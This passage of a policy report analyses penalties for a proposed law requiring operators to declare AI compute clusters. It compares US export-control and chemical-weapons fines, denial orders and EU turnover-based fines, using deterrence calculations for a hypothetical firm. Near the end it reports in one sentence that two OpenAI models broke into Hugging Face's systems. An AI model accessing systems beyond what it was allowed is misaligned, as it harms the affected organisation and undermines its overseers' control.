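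The American figures in the table are civil penalties and exclude any criminal fine, while the British ones are criminal fines. The nuclear figures do not include any adjustment for inflation. If the nuclear cap applied to chips, the example firm would still pay only the price of four H100s. The longer prison term matters more because it makes the offence a felony and gives prosecutors more reason to pursue the people responsible.

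### The enforcement record

The Bureau of Industry and Security appears to have imposed a penalty in only one case under the chemical weapons rules. As of October 2025, its public list of cases, *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations*, had a single entry, GEOMET Technologies (CWCR-1). Another Bureau page lists that case alongside 96 from 2007 to 2025 under a different law, which restricts American companies from joining certain foreign boycotts.

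GEOMET agreed in March 2011 to pay $35,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011* lists five charges of wilfully failing to declare and three of wilfully failing to keep records. The undeclared activities included storing one Schedule 1 chemical and producing and consuming another. The maximum penalty for the eight charges, at $5,000 each, was $40,000. The company paid almost 90% of that, so the cap did more than any leniency to limit the penalty.

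The report does not explain how the Bureau discovered the omissions. One record-keeping charge refers to a chemical whose consumption GEOMET had declared, which suggests that the company had filed at least some information. If so, the case resembles that of a known operator filing an incomplete declaration more than that of an operator hiding a site entirely.

One penalty in about 26 years could mean that nearly all companies comply or that the government rarely finds those that don't. In fiscal year 2011, 569 American facilities and trading companies filed declarations or reports, and the OPCW inspected 23 plants. The Bureau of Industry and Security may also have dealt with minor failures informally, as it does in export control, where it sent 227 warning letters that year. It has imposed large penalties under other laws, totaling about $324 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its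 *Annual Report to Congress* for that year.

British records do not settle the question either. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero deals with about 350 organisations a year. It reports that the OPCW inspected five sites in 2025, two of them at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down, and that no inspection left an issue unresolved. The report mentions no penalties and no undeclared plants. There appears to be no published case, in Britain or elsewhere, of inspectors finding a commercial plant that its owner had not declared at all.

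The OPCW has found undeclared sites that belonged to a state. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and promised to give up its chemical weapons, but the OPCW believed Syria's declaration was incomplete. In May 2026 an AFP story on Space War, a military news site, described a search of several undeclared Syrian locations that uncovered dozens of munitions and thousands of pages of documents. The new Syrian authorities, who took power after the government that made the declaration fell, supported the inspectors.

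## Transaction-based fines and trading bans in export-control law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose much stronger penalties for export-control violations than those in the chemical weapons rules. The maximum fine increases with the value of the transaction and can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS can also ban a company from trading in controlled goods, which a technology company might fear more than a fine.

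Export controls restrict which goods and technologies companies may send abroad, and to whom. They cover advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. An exporter usually needs a licence to supply controlled goods to a foreign organisation on the government's Entity List.

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil fine for each violation is $300,000 or twice "the value of the transaction that is the basis of the violation", whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed sum to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. It stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price index needed for the annual adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026*.

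Unlike the chemical weapons rules, the Act does not generally require wilfulness for a civil fine. The company has a right to an agency hearing before it pays. A wilful breach is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

### How BIS sets a fine

BIS settles most of its cases, following the guidelines in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766* of its regulations. It can close a minor case with a warning letter, or require training and audits without a fine. If it wants a fine, it decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning serious enough to call for a strong response. It gives most weight to whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the breach harmed national security or foreign policy.

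BIS then sets a base penalty, which can be up to the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and up to the statutory cap in an egregious one. For a large deal, the cap is twice the transaction's value. Both limits fall by half if the company reported its own breach.

BIS raises the base penalty for concealment, a pattern of violations, senior managers' involvement and a deliberate decision not to report a significant breach that the company had found. BIS lowers it for prompt corrective action and exceptional cooperation. A company's size, record and compliance programme can raise or lower the penalty. BIS also considers how the penalty will affect other companies in the industry, a deterrence factor that the chemical weapons list does not include.

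These factors would help if knowledge of the example firm's cluster were scattered among its departments. BIS considers whether a company organized its business to avoid knowing about a breach or for a legitimate purpose. The missing declaration would be enough to make the firm liable, but what each employee knew would affect the size of the fine.

Under the guidelines in force before September 2024, a company that disclosed an ordinary violation involving a $100 million transaction faced a base penalty of at most $125,000, an example BIS gives in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). The maximum for the same violation is now $50 million. BIS also removed fixed ranges for discounts, such as up to 25% for a first offence, because companies had come to think they were entitled to them. This makes it harder for a company to calculate in advance what a breach would cost, but also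 harder to tell whether BIS has treated it like its competitors.

BIS can suspend all or part of a fine during a probationary period and demand the full amount if the company breaks the settlement's terms. In April 2026 BIS settled with Coastal, a California manufacturer that had sold $400,088 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports 18 violations and a $1.7 million fine, which BIS suspended for a year on condition that the company trained its staff and audited its exports. Arnold & Porter's *BIS settles with semiconductor equipment manufacturer* (2026) attributes the suspension to Coastal's limited ability to pay. The example firm would be unlikely to qualify for a suspension on that ground.

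### An omission has no transaction

If a compute law copied the Act's fixed sum, the example firm's five missed filings would cost it at most about $1.9 million. That is almost 40 times the chemical weapons figure, but only about ten minutes of the firm's turnover, or the price of 60 of its 20,000 chips. If the chip purchase counted as the transaction, the cap for a single violation would be about $1.25 billion, so most of the legal dispute would be over what counts as a transaction.

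The Act already makes it unlawful to break a reporting requirement. An exporter's report normally concerns a shipment, so the transaction behind a violation is fairly easy to identify. But a compute declaration concerns chips that an operator owns or uses. The example firm could argue that it bought its chips legally, perhaps long before the duty to declare began, and that its only breach was failing to declare them afterwards.

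If BIS cannot establish a transaction's value from invoices and similar documents, the guidelines allow it to use the market value of the goods or the economic benefit to the company. This still requires a transaction, and the firm would deny that there was one. A legislature could avoid the dispute by basing the fine on "the value of the undeclared hardware".

If fines are based on hardware value, an authority can get the figure from the seller's invoices without guessing what the firm hoped to earn. Such fines also preserve marginal deterrence, because the cap rises with the number of chips hidden. At twice the purchase price, it would be $1.25 million for 20 chips and $1.25 billion for 20,000.

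The main objection is that the price of the chips is a poor measure of the gain from hiding them. In an export case, the transaction value is normally what the seller received, and the seller's profit is usually well below that, so a fine of twice the value is several times the gain. The owner of a cluster paid the purchase price, and its gain depends on what it does with the chips. A fine of $1.25 billion would deter a firm that stood to gain $200 million if the chance of detection were above 16%, but it would not deter a firm that stood to gain $2 billion, even if that firm were certain to be caught.

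Firms could also find ways to reduce a fine based on prices. A fine based on the chips' market value at discovery would shrink the longer the firm hid them. BIS generally values a lease at the lease price, which might be much less than the price of the goods. A company that designs its own chips may pay only the cost of making them. A fixed sum for each undeclared H100-equivalent would treat all these firms alike. At $62,500 each, the example firm would face the same $1.25 billion cap, though the legislature would have to review the sum as computing became cheaper.

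Either version might be harsh on small operators. A university that forgot to declare 17 H100s, worth about $530,000, would face a maximum fine of more than $1 million. BIS's practice suggests that the university would probably get a warning letter instead, but that would be at the authority's discretion.

A compute law should not copy the BIS mitigating factor under which a fine may be reduced if BIS would probably have approved the export had the company applied for a licence. Almost any firm running existing AI models on an undeclared cluster could say that the authority would have let it continue, even though the register is meant to include such clusters too.

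### What companies have paid

In April 2023, Seagate, an American hard-drive maker, agreed to pay $300 million, the largest stand-alone penalty BIS has imposed. BIS alleged that Seagate had sold more than 7 million drives to Huawei, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, without a licence. The sales were worth about $1.1 billion, so the fine was a little over a quarter of their value, but BIS estimated that it was more than twice Seagate's profit on them. A $300 million fine would still not deter a company that expected to make $150 million and put its chance of punishment below 50%.

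In July 2025 Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, settled parallel criminal and civil cases over exports to Chinese organisations that supported military supercomputing. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) puts the combined penalties at more than $140 million. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, testified to Congress that the civil part was $95 million, but his testimony does not give the value of the exports (Peters, 2026).

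Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, appears to have reached the largest chip-related settlement of 2026. In 2021 and 2022 it shipped ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 such deliveries to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. They were worth about $126 million, and BIS (2026) imposed a penalty of twice that amount, the statutory maximum. The company also had to audit its exports, and the employees and executives responsible no longer work there.

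Applied Materials had wrongly concluded that assembling the machines in Korea took them outside American rules, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks. It still received the maximum penalty. Under a similar law, a cloud company that misread the definition of a cluster might also face the maximum.

*Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales* (Morales, 2026) reports another case against a Huawei supplier. Bosch, a German engineering company, sold Huawei controlled goods and software between 2020 and 2024.

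| Company | Settlement | Goods | Transaction value | Civil fine | Fine as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | April 2023 | Hard drives | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Applied Materials | February 2026 | Chip-making machines | About $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
| Coastal | April 2026 | Brushes | $400,088 | $1.7 million, suspended | 425% |
| Bosch | June 2026 | Goods and software | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |

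BIS could fine Coastal up to $6.7 million, more than twice the value of its sales, because it could apply the fixed sum to each of the 18 violations. The fixed sum therefore matters most when a company makes many small deals, and the multiple matters most when the deals are large. Large companies can settle far below the cap, as Seagate and Bosch did. Most settlements are below the maximum, often by a wide margin, according to Mondaq's *Export enforcement update*. At Seagate's ratio, a fine based on the example firm's hardware would be about $170 million, less than the firm's $200 million gain.

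### Denial orders

A denial order bans a company from transactions covered by the export regulations and makes it illegal for anyone else to take part in such exports with that company. The order can cover all such transactions or only certain goods, destinations or customers. To stop an imminent or continuing violation, the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without hearing the company first, and can renew it. After a criminal conviction, a ban can last up to ten years.

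The government can extend that longer ban to other companies connected to the offender through ownership or control, if it proves the connection. So a parent company that put its hidden cluster in a subsidiary too poor to pay the fine could still lose its own access to chips.

A cloud company has to keep buying chips to grow and to replace old ones. If it were based outside the United States, a full denial order would cut it off from NVIDIA and other American suppliers. It could keep earning money from its existing chips for a while, but its competitors would soon have faster ones. If a two-year ban cost the example firm 5% of its turnover, it would lose $10 billion in sales, eight times the hardware-based fine, although the loss of profit would be smaller.

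A denial order might hurt an American cloud company less. The Act refers to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so the order probably would not stop the company from buying chips in the United States for a data centre there. A compute law would need its own purchasing ban that made it illegal to supply AI chips to a named company anywhere in the state's jurisdiction.

Access to a market can be worth much more to a company than the fine for breaking the rules. Kharon reports that Applied Materials changed its production process partly because it feared that waiting for a licence could put $1 billion a year of business at risk. The company paid a fine of about a quarter of that annual sum.

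Suppliers can cut off a company without any formal order. According to the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026), investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company they suspected of export violations. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The investigation was still open in November 2026. A cloud company suspected of hiding a cluster might similarly lose its main supplier long before a court heard its case, and it would have no order to appeal.

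### Whether a regulator would dare to ban a critical supplier

Hospitals, banks and government departments may run on the example firm's servers. A ban that seriously damaged the firm would also hurt them. A government in a technological race might also not want to weaken one of its own leading companies. The firm would know this and could treat the threat of a ban as a bluff.

In the best-known case, BIS imposed a seven-year denial order on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018 for breaking an earlier settlement. Because ZTE relied on American components, it stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow. The government was willing to ban a very large company, but not to let the ban destroy it. An American company with influential customers at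 home could expect at least as much leniency.

BIS has been more cautious with American companies. Its settlement with Applied Materials included a three-year denial order, but suspended it for as long as the company kept to the terms, an arrangement Mondaq compares to the sword of Damocles. A suspended ban is a more believable threat than an immediate one because the company can avoid it by complying, and the regulator has a clear reason to impose it if the company does not. But it deters only a second offence, because a firm deciding whether to hide its first cluster would see that the settlement imposed a fine and some audits but no immediate ban.

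A milder ban could deter more than a severe one if the authority is more likely to impose it. Suppose a full ban would cost the example firm $20 billion, but the firm thinks there is only a 1% chance that the authority would impose it after finding the cluster. If the chance of detection is 10%, the threat adds $20 million to the expected penalty. A one-year ban on buying new chips would add $100 million if it cost the firm $2 billion and had a 50% chance of being imposed after detection. The authority would have less reason to hesitate over this ban because existing customers would keep their servers.

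The authority could also make the milder ban harder to waive. For example, the law could automatically suspend new chip purchases until the firm had declared all its clusters and an independent auditor had checked the list. The firm could end the ban quickly by complying. The suspension would be less useful against a firm that already had all the chips it needed for a secret training run.

### Fines as a cost of doing business

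American officials say that the fines have been too low. In February 2026 Peters told Congress that the Act's financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". Alvarez & Marsal also quote Peters as saying that companies too often treat the penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, said that before the second Trump administration too many businesses had seen export controls as a cost rather than "a reason to change behavior", but that this had since changed dramatically (Kessler 2026).

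Kessler cites as evidence the rise in total penalties from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This shows more enforcement, but not necessarily better compliance, and a few large cases can account for much of a year's total. Since the statutory formula stayed the same, low caps cannot have been the only problem, and BIS had been collecting far less than the law allowed.

Peters asked Congress for higher caps, pointing out that the limit for illegal arms exports is about $1.2 million per violation. A House bill, *Increase of Civil Penalties Under Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025), would raise the fixed cap to $1.2 million and the transaction-based cap from two to four times the transaction's value. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44–0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025). In June, Senators Kennedy and Kim introduced a bill with the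 same figures. The legislation was still pending in September, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

The table applies the current and proposed formulas to the example firm. The hardware rows assume the law counts all five missed filings as one violation based on the $625 million purchase.

| Formula | Highest fine | Detection probability needed to deter a $200 million gain | Detection probability needed to deter a $2 billion gain |
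|---|---|---|---|
| $374,474 per filing | $1.9 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| $1.2 million per filing | $6 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| Twice the hardware value | $1.25 billion | Above 16% | Cannot deter |
| Four times the hardware value | $2.5 billion | Above 8% | Above 80% |

Raising the fixed sum would make almost no difference to a firm of this size. A higher multiple would matter more, but mainly in egregious cases, because BIS's guidelines cap the base penalty in an ordinary case at the value of the transaction. The bill would leave that cap in place unless BIS also changed the guidelines.

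Congress is also considering giving investigators more time. In 2024 it extended the limitation period for breaches of economic sanctions from five years to ten but left export-control cases at five, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trade sanction statute of limitations doubled* (2024). Mondaq's *BIS budget request FY2027* reports that Peters supported a ten-year period for export-control cases too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make that change in April 2026. A Senate version, *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), followed in August. It would cover both civil and criminal cases, and a civil case would meet the deadline if a charging letter was issued within the ten years.

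A longer limitation period would be especially useful against a firm that hid a cluster briefly and then dismantled it. If the example firm dismantled its cluster after 400 days, and a five-year limit ran from each missed filing, the firm could no longer face civil fines about six years after its first breach. With a 10% chance of discovery and punishment each year, the total chance would be 47%, and a fine above about $430 million would deter a $200 million gain. A ten-year limit would raise the chance to 69% and lower the necessary fine to about $290 million.

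The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a dismantled cluster uses no electricity and has no cooling towers to photograph. Investigators would depend on former employees and old documents. The Senate bill would keep the rule that exporters must retain records for five years. Unless BIS extended that rule, a company could legally discard the evidence halfway through the period in which the government could charge it.

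## Turnover-based fines in European Union law

European Union law caps fines at a percentage of the offender's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whatever the breach was worth. This avoids the dispute over which transaction lies behind an omission. Under a compute law with a 3% cap, the example firm could owe up to $3 billion, and nobody would have to value its chips or estimate its gain.

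The percentage sets only the maximum fine, and the actual fine can be a tiny fraction of it. Danish prosecutors charged Ilva, a furniture chain, with keeping data on at least 350,000 former customers for too long under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The 4% cap was about 72 million kroner based on Ilva's own turnover and about 260 million based on its whole group's. The prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million, and the first court imposed 100,000. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the group's turnover determines the cap but that the fine must be proportionate to the breach.

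### Whose turnover counts

The Court took this approach from competition law, which applies to "undertakings" rather than to individual companies. An undertaking is any entity engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal form, and it can include a parent and all the subsidiaries it controls. In Akzo Nobel (2009), the Court held that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary is presumed to exercise decisive influence over it. The parent is then liable for the subsidiary's fine unless it shows that the subsidiary decided its own conduct.

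Basing the cap on the group's turnover blocks the simplest way to lower it, which is to put the cluster in a small subsidiary. If the example firm put its hidden cluster in a subsidiary with a turnover of $50 million, a 3% cap would be $1.5 million based on the subsidiary's turnover and $3 billion based on the group's.

EU laws differ in how clearly they define whose turnover counts. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms, defines an undertaking as the whole group. The AI Act uses the word in Article 99 without defining it, and Article 101 refers only to the turnover of "providers" of AI models. A subsidiary that was legally the provider might argue that only its own sales count. In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reportedly considered including the revenue of SpaceX and other private companies controlled by Elon Musk when calculating the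 maximum fine for X, Musk's social network. A compute law could avoid such arguments by explicitly basing the cap on the whole group's turnover.

Having knowledge scattered among its staff protects a company less under these EU provisions than under American laws that require wilfulness. Most of the EU provisions require intention or negligence, and in the Deutsche Wohnen case in 2023 the Court held that a GDPR fine does not depend on managers having known about the breach. The example firm could therefore owe a large fine even if its purchasing staff, engineers and lawyer had never shared what they knew.

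### The caps compared

Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the penalties in the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online services. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has the text of the Digital Markets Act. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004), usually called the Merger Regulation, sets the rules on company mergers. For the AI Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the fines for AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 101* gives those for the general-purpose models on which many systems run.

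| Law | Cap for main breaches | Cap for incorrect or incomplete information | The example firm's two caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 99 (systems) | 3%, or 7% for banned uses of AI | 1% | $3 billion or $7 billion; $1 billion |
| AI Act, Article 101 (models) | 3% | 3% | $3 billion; $3 billion |
| Digital Services Act, Article 52 | 6% | 1% | $6 billion; $1 billion |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 30 | 10%, or 20% for a repeated breach | 1% | $10 billion or $20 billion; $1 billion |
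| GDPR, Article 83 | 2% or 4% | 2% or 4%, depending on the duty | $2 billion or $4 billion for either |
| Merger Regulation, Article 14 | 10% | 1% | $10 billion; $1 billion |

The AI Act and the GDPR also pair each percentage with a fixed sum, such as €15 million with 3%. The fixed sums are alternative caps, not minimum fines, and the higher of the two caps applies to a large company. The fixed sums make no difference for the example firm.

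Even the lowest of these percentages allows fines far above the American caps. At 1%, the example firm's maximum fine is about 20,000 times the $48,120 it would owe under the chemical weapons rules.

| Cap | Highest fine | Detection probability needed to deter a $200 million gain | Detection probability needed to deter a $2 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 billion | Above 20% | Cannot deter |
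| 3% | $3 billion | Above 7% | Above 67% |
| 6% | $6 billion | Above 3% | Above 33% |
| 10% | $10 billion | Above 2% | Above 20% |

These figures assume that the authority imposes the maximum, which EU authorities almost never do. Article 99 directs them to consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the company's size, its financial gain, its cooperation and how the authority learned of the breach. Article 101 lists only the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with proportionality and any commitments the company has made. Neither list includes the chance that the breach would have gone undetected.

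### Why the lower tier suits a register badly

EU legislators usually treat supplying incorrect or incomplete information as a procedural offence. The Commission requests documents to help it decide something else, such as whether a merger would harm competition, so an incomplete answer delays the case but is not the main offence. The purpose of a compute cluster register, however, is to obtain the information itself. A legislature that copied the 1% tier would therefore apply its lowest cap to its most important breach.

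The laws also differ in how they penalize companies that file nothing. Under the Merger Regulation, a company that completes a merger without the required notification faces the 10% cap, while one that notifies with false information faces a 1% cap. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company large enough to qualify as a "gatekeeper", the act's term for the owner of an important platform, faces a 1% cap whether it fails to notify the Commission or sends it wrong figures.

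If a compute law followed the Merger Regulation, the example firm could cut its maximum fine from $10 billion to $1 billion by filing a list that omits one cluster instead of filing nothing. The missing cluster would be just as well hidden, and perhaps better, because a firm that files on time attracts less suspicion. The law should therefore apply the higher maximum to the omission of a whole cluster, whether or not the operator files a form, and keep the lower maximum for mistakes such as a wrong serial number.

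Article 101 of the AI Act comes closest to a turnover-based fine for undeclared compute clusters. It allows fines of up to 3% of turnover for both substantive breaches and bad information, and it applies to an existing duty to report computing power. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. A company that fails to notify the Commission risks this fine. But the duty covers models rather than chips, so a company could comply with it while owning any number of undeclared clusters.

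### What companies have paid for bad information

In 2014, while buying WhatsApp for $19 billion, Facebook told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services. Two years later WhatsApp announced that it would begin linking them. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for misleading it. The merger approval stood, and the fine was well under 1% of the purchase price.

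In 2017, when General Electric (GE) was buying a maker of wind-turbine blades, it told the European Commission that it was not developing an offshore turbine more powerful than its existing one. Someone outside the company told the Commission that GE was already offering such a turbine to customers. GE withdrew its notification and filed a correct one, and the Commission approved the deal. In April 2019, the Commission fined GE €52 million for the incorrect information in the first notification.

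The case most similar to hiding a cluster involved Sigma-Aldrich, an American chemicals company that the German firm Merck took over in 2015. To get the Commission's approval, the companies had to sell part of Sigma-Aldrich's business to a competitor. Sigma-Aldrich did not disclose a research project closely linked to that business, and the Commission concluded that the company had wanted to avoid handing the project over. The Commission fined Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in May 2021.

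The Commission first fined a company for an incomplete reply in an antitrust investigation on 8 September 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission imposes first ever fine for incomplete reply to information request*. Eurofield, a French maker of artificial turf, left documents out of its reply to a request in 2023 and out of a second reply. According to the Commission's announcement, *Commission fines Eurofield SAS and Unanime Sport SAS for providing incomplete information*, Eurofield and its former parent eventually admitted the breach and supplied the missing documents, including some the Commission had not noticed were missing. They paid €172,000, which A&O Shearman's *EC imposes unprecedented fine for the provision of incomplete information* puts at 0.3% of their combined turnover, after a 30% discount for cooperation.

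The table applies each company's percentage to the example firm. The percentages for Facebook and GE are based on their turnover in the year before the fine, and the percentage for Sigma-Aldrich is based on its own sales in 2014, its last full year as an independent company.

| Company | Fine | Approximate share of turnover | Same share of the example firm's turnover | Detection probability needed to deter a $200 million gain |
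|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | €110 million | 0.44% | $440 million | Above 45% |
| GE | €52 million | 0.05% | $50 million | Cannot deter |
| Sigma-Aldrich | €7.5 million | 0.36% | $360 million | Above 56% |
| Eurofield | €172,000 | 0.3% | $300 million | Above 67% |

GE, with annual turnover of more than $120 billion, is the closest of the four to the example firm in size, and it paid by far the smallest share of its turnover. Sigma-Aldrich's fine would also have been a tiny share, about 0.04%, if the Commission had measured it against Merck's 2020 turnover. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that officials partly consider the absolute size of a fine and find it hard to demand billions for giving misleading information.

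All four companies were also already dealing with the Commission, so it knew whom to question. It learned the truth from WhatsApp's announcement in one case and from an outsider in another. These cases show little about how the Commission would find or treat a company that had never come forward.

Some fines in the 10% tier have been a larger share of turnover. Marine Harvest, a Norwegian salmon producer, bought control of a rival in 2012 before notifying the Commission, and paid €20 million, or roughly 0.8% of its turnover. Illumina, an American gene-sequencing company, completed its purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail in 2021 while the Commission was still investigating. The Commission found that Illumina had deliberately weighed the likely fine against the profits from closing early and the fee it would owe if the deal failed, which is almost exactly the calculation in Becker's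 model. In 2023 the Commission fined Illumina €432 million, about 10% of its turnover. The Commission withdrew the fine the next year after the Court of Justice ruled that it had lacked jurisdiction over the merger.

### The first fines under the digital laws

The Commission issued its first fines under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Each fine was between 0.1% and 0.2% of the company's 2024 turnover, while the Act allows up to 10%.

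The first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, is the closest of these cases to a failure to report. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した*, a Japanese record of the case, lists three breaches: misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers seeking public data. Two of these concern information that X should have made available, but the 6% cap applied because the act itself required X to make it available.

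The Commission then fined the online shop Temu €200 million in 2026 and accepted its plan for improvements that October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026). It also fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit and unsafe goods, the largest Digital Services Act fine as of July, according to Stan's *AliExpress fine* (2026). Both fines are around 0.4% of the parent group's recent annual turnover. At that rate, the example firm would pay $400 million, which would deter a $200 million gain only if the chance of detection were above 50%.

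### Payments that grow until the company complies

Besides fining a company for a past breach, EU authorities can impose a periodic penalty payment to end a continuing one. The company owes this payment for every day it disobeys an order, and the usual maximum is 5% of its average daily turnover. The example firm turns over about $274 million a day, so it would owe up to $13.7 million for each day of refusal. At that maximum, 15 days of refusal would cost it more than the $200 million it stood to gain.

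Article 76 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission use periodic penalty payments to compel a very large platform to answer a formal request for information correctly and completely. The Digital Markets Act has a similar rule and lets the Commission reduce the total once the company complies. The possible reduction gives a company that is already late a reason to comply, although a company that expects it may also delay a little longer.

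The best-known test involved Microsoft, which the Commission fined €497 million in 2004 and ordered to give competitors complete and accurate technical information about Windows. The Commission decided that Microsoft's documents were still inadequate and in 2006 imposed a penalty of €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days. Two years later it added €899 million because Microsoft had charged competitors too much for the information. A court later reduced that amount to €860 million. Microsoft paid more than twice as much for disobeying the order as for the original offence. It resisted for years, which suggests that €1.5 million a day was too little to make a company of that size comply.

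These periodic payments run from a date the authority sets in its decision, not from the day the breach began, so the example firm would owe none for the 400 days before its cluster was found. An authority could order every large operator to list all its sites and threaten daily payments for an incomplete list, but it would have no reason to impose them if it believed a false list. The payments therefore work well for getting a declaration from a firm already under suspicion, but poorly for deterring one that expects to stay hidden. Some American proposals instead let fines build up from the first day of the breach.

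### The AI Act's fining powers in late 2026

The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced AI, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission appears not to have imposed any fine under Article 101 by early December. This is unsurprising, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings and requires the Commission to show it the documents the findings rely on.

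Under the same regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for continuing conduct the five years begin only when the conduct stops. Steps in the investigation restart the five-year period, generally up to a limit of ten years. If a compute law treated a failure to declare a cluster as continuing until the operator corrected it, a firm could not escape a fine by hiding the cluster for six years.

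The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change Article 101 but gave the AI Office new powers over some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. A chip inspectorate would need much the same powers. But the AI Office's powers extend only to premises in the EU, so officials could not use them to enter a data centre in Texas.

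artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* sets out the new penalties. A company that ignores a formal information order risks 3% of its turnover, while one that answers misleadingly risks only 1%, which again makes a lie cheaper than silence. The article also introduces periodic payments of up to "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". Read literally, the second half of that phrase could mean $5 billion a day for the example firm. The legislators almost certainly meant average daily turnover, as in the other digital laws.

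These daily payments apply to the systems in the AI Office's remit. Article 101 mentions periodic payments when it explains how to set the amount, but it does not authorise the Commission to impose them. A company that refused to provide information about a model would therefore seem to face a fine of up to 3% but no daily payment.

National authorities enforce much of the rest of the act, and they are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The article reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the act, objected that the EU, which can impose billion-euro fines, had learned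 of this from a company blog post.

### Companies with too little turnover, or too much

Turnover doesn't measure the harm or the gain from hiding a cluster, so a fine capped at a percentage of turnover can be far too low for a smaller company. Under a 3% cap, a company with a turnover of $3 billion could be fined at most $90 million. If it gained $200 million by hiding a cluster as large as the example firm's, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

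The mismatch is worst for young AI laboratories, which can raise money for chips long before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product. Under Article 101, a laboratory with no sales would face the €15 million cap, which is less than 3% of the price of 20,000 H100s. Article 99 sets even lower caps for small and medium-sized companies, which get the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage. A laboratory with 200 employees and a turnover of €20 million could count as one of these however many chips it owned, and its 3% cap would be €600,000, or zero if it had no turnover.

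The July amendments extended this relief to companies with up to 749 employees, except for fines on banned uses of AI. Although this may be sensible for a maker of office software, it would be a serious loophole in a compute law, because training an advanced model requires many chips but relatively few employees.

A company that exists only to own one data centre might also have very little turnover. Parent liability deals with this when one firm owns the whole company, but large data centres often have several owners. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own a campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of it and Meta owns 20%. The law would not presume that a 20% shareholder controls the company, so an authority would have to prove control from contracts and day-to-day decisions, which could take years. A compute law could avoid the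 problem by making both the owner of the chips and the company that uses them responsible for the declaration.

A fine based on a percentage of turnover can also be too harsh. A supermarket group with a turnover of $100 billion and a 2% profit margin earns $2 billion a year, so a 3% fine would equal a year and a half of profit. A software company with the same turnover and a 30% margin would earn that amount in about five weeks. If the supermarket's research team forgot to declare three servers, a $3 billion cap would be far out of proportion to the offence.

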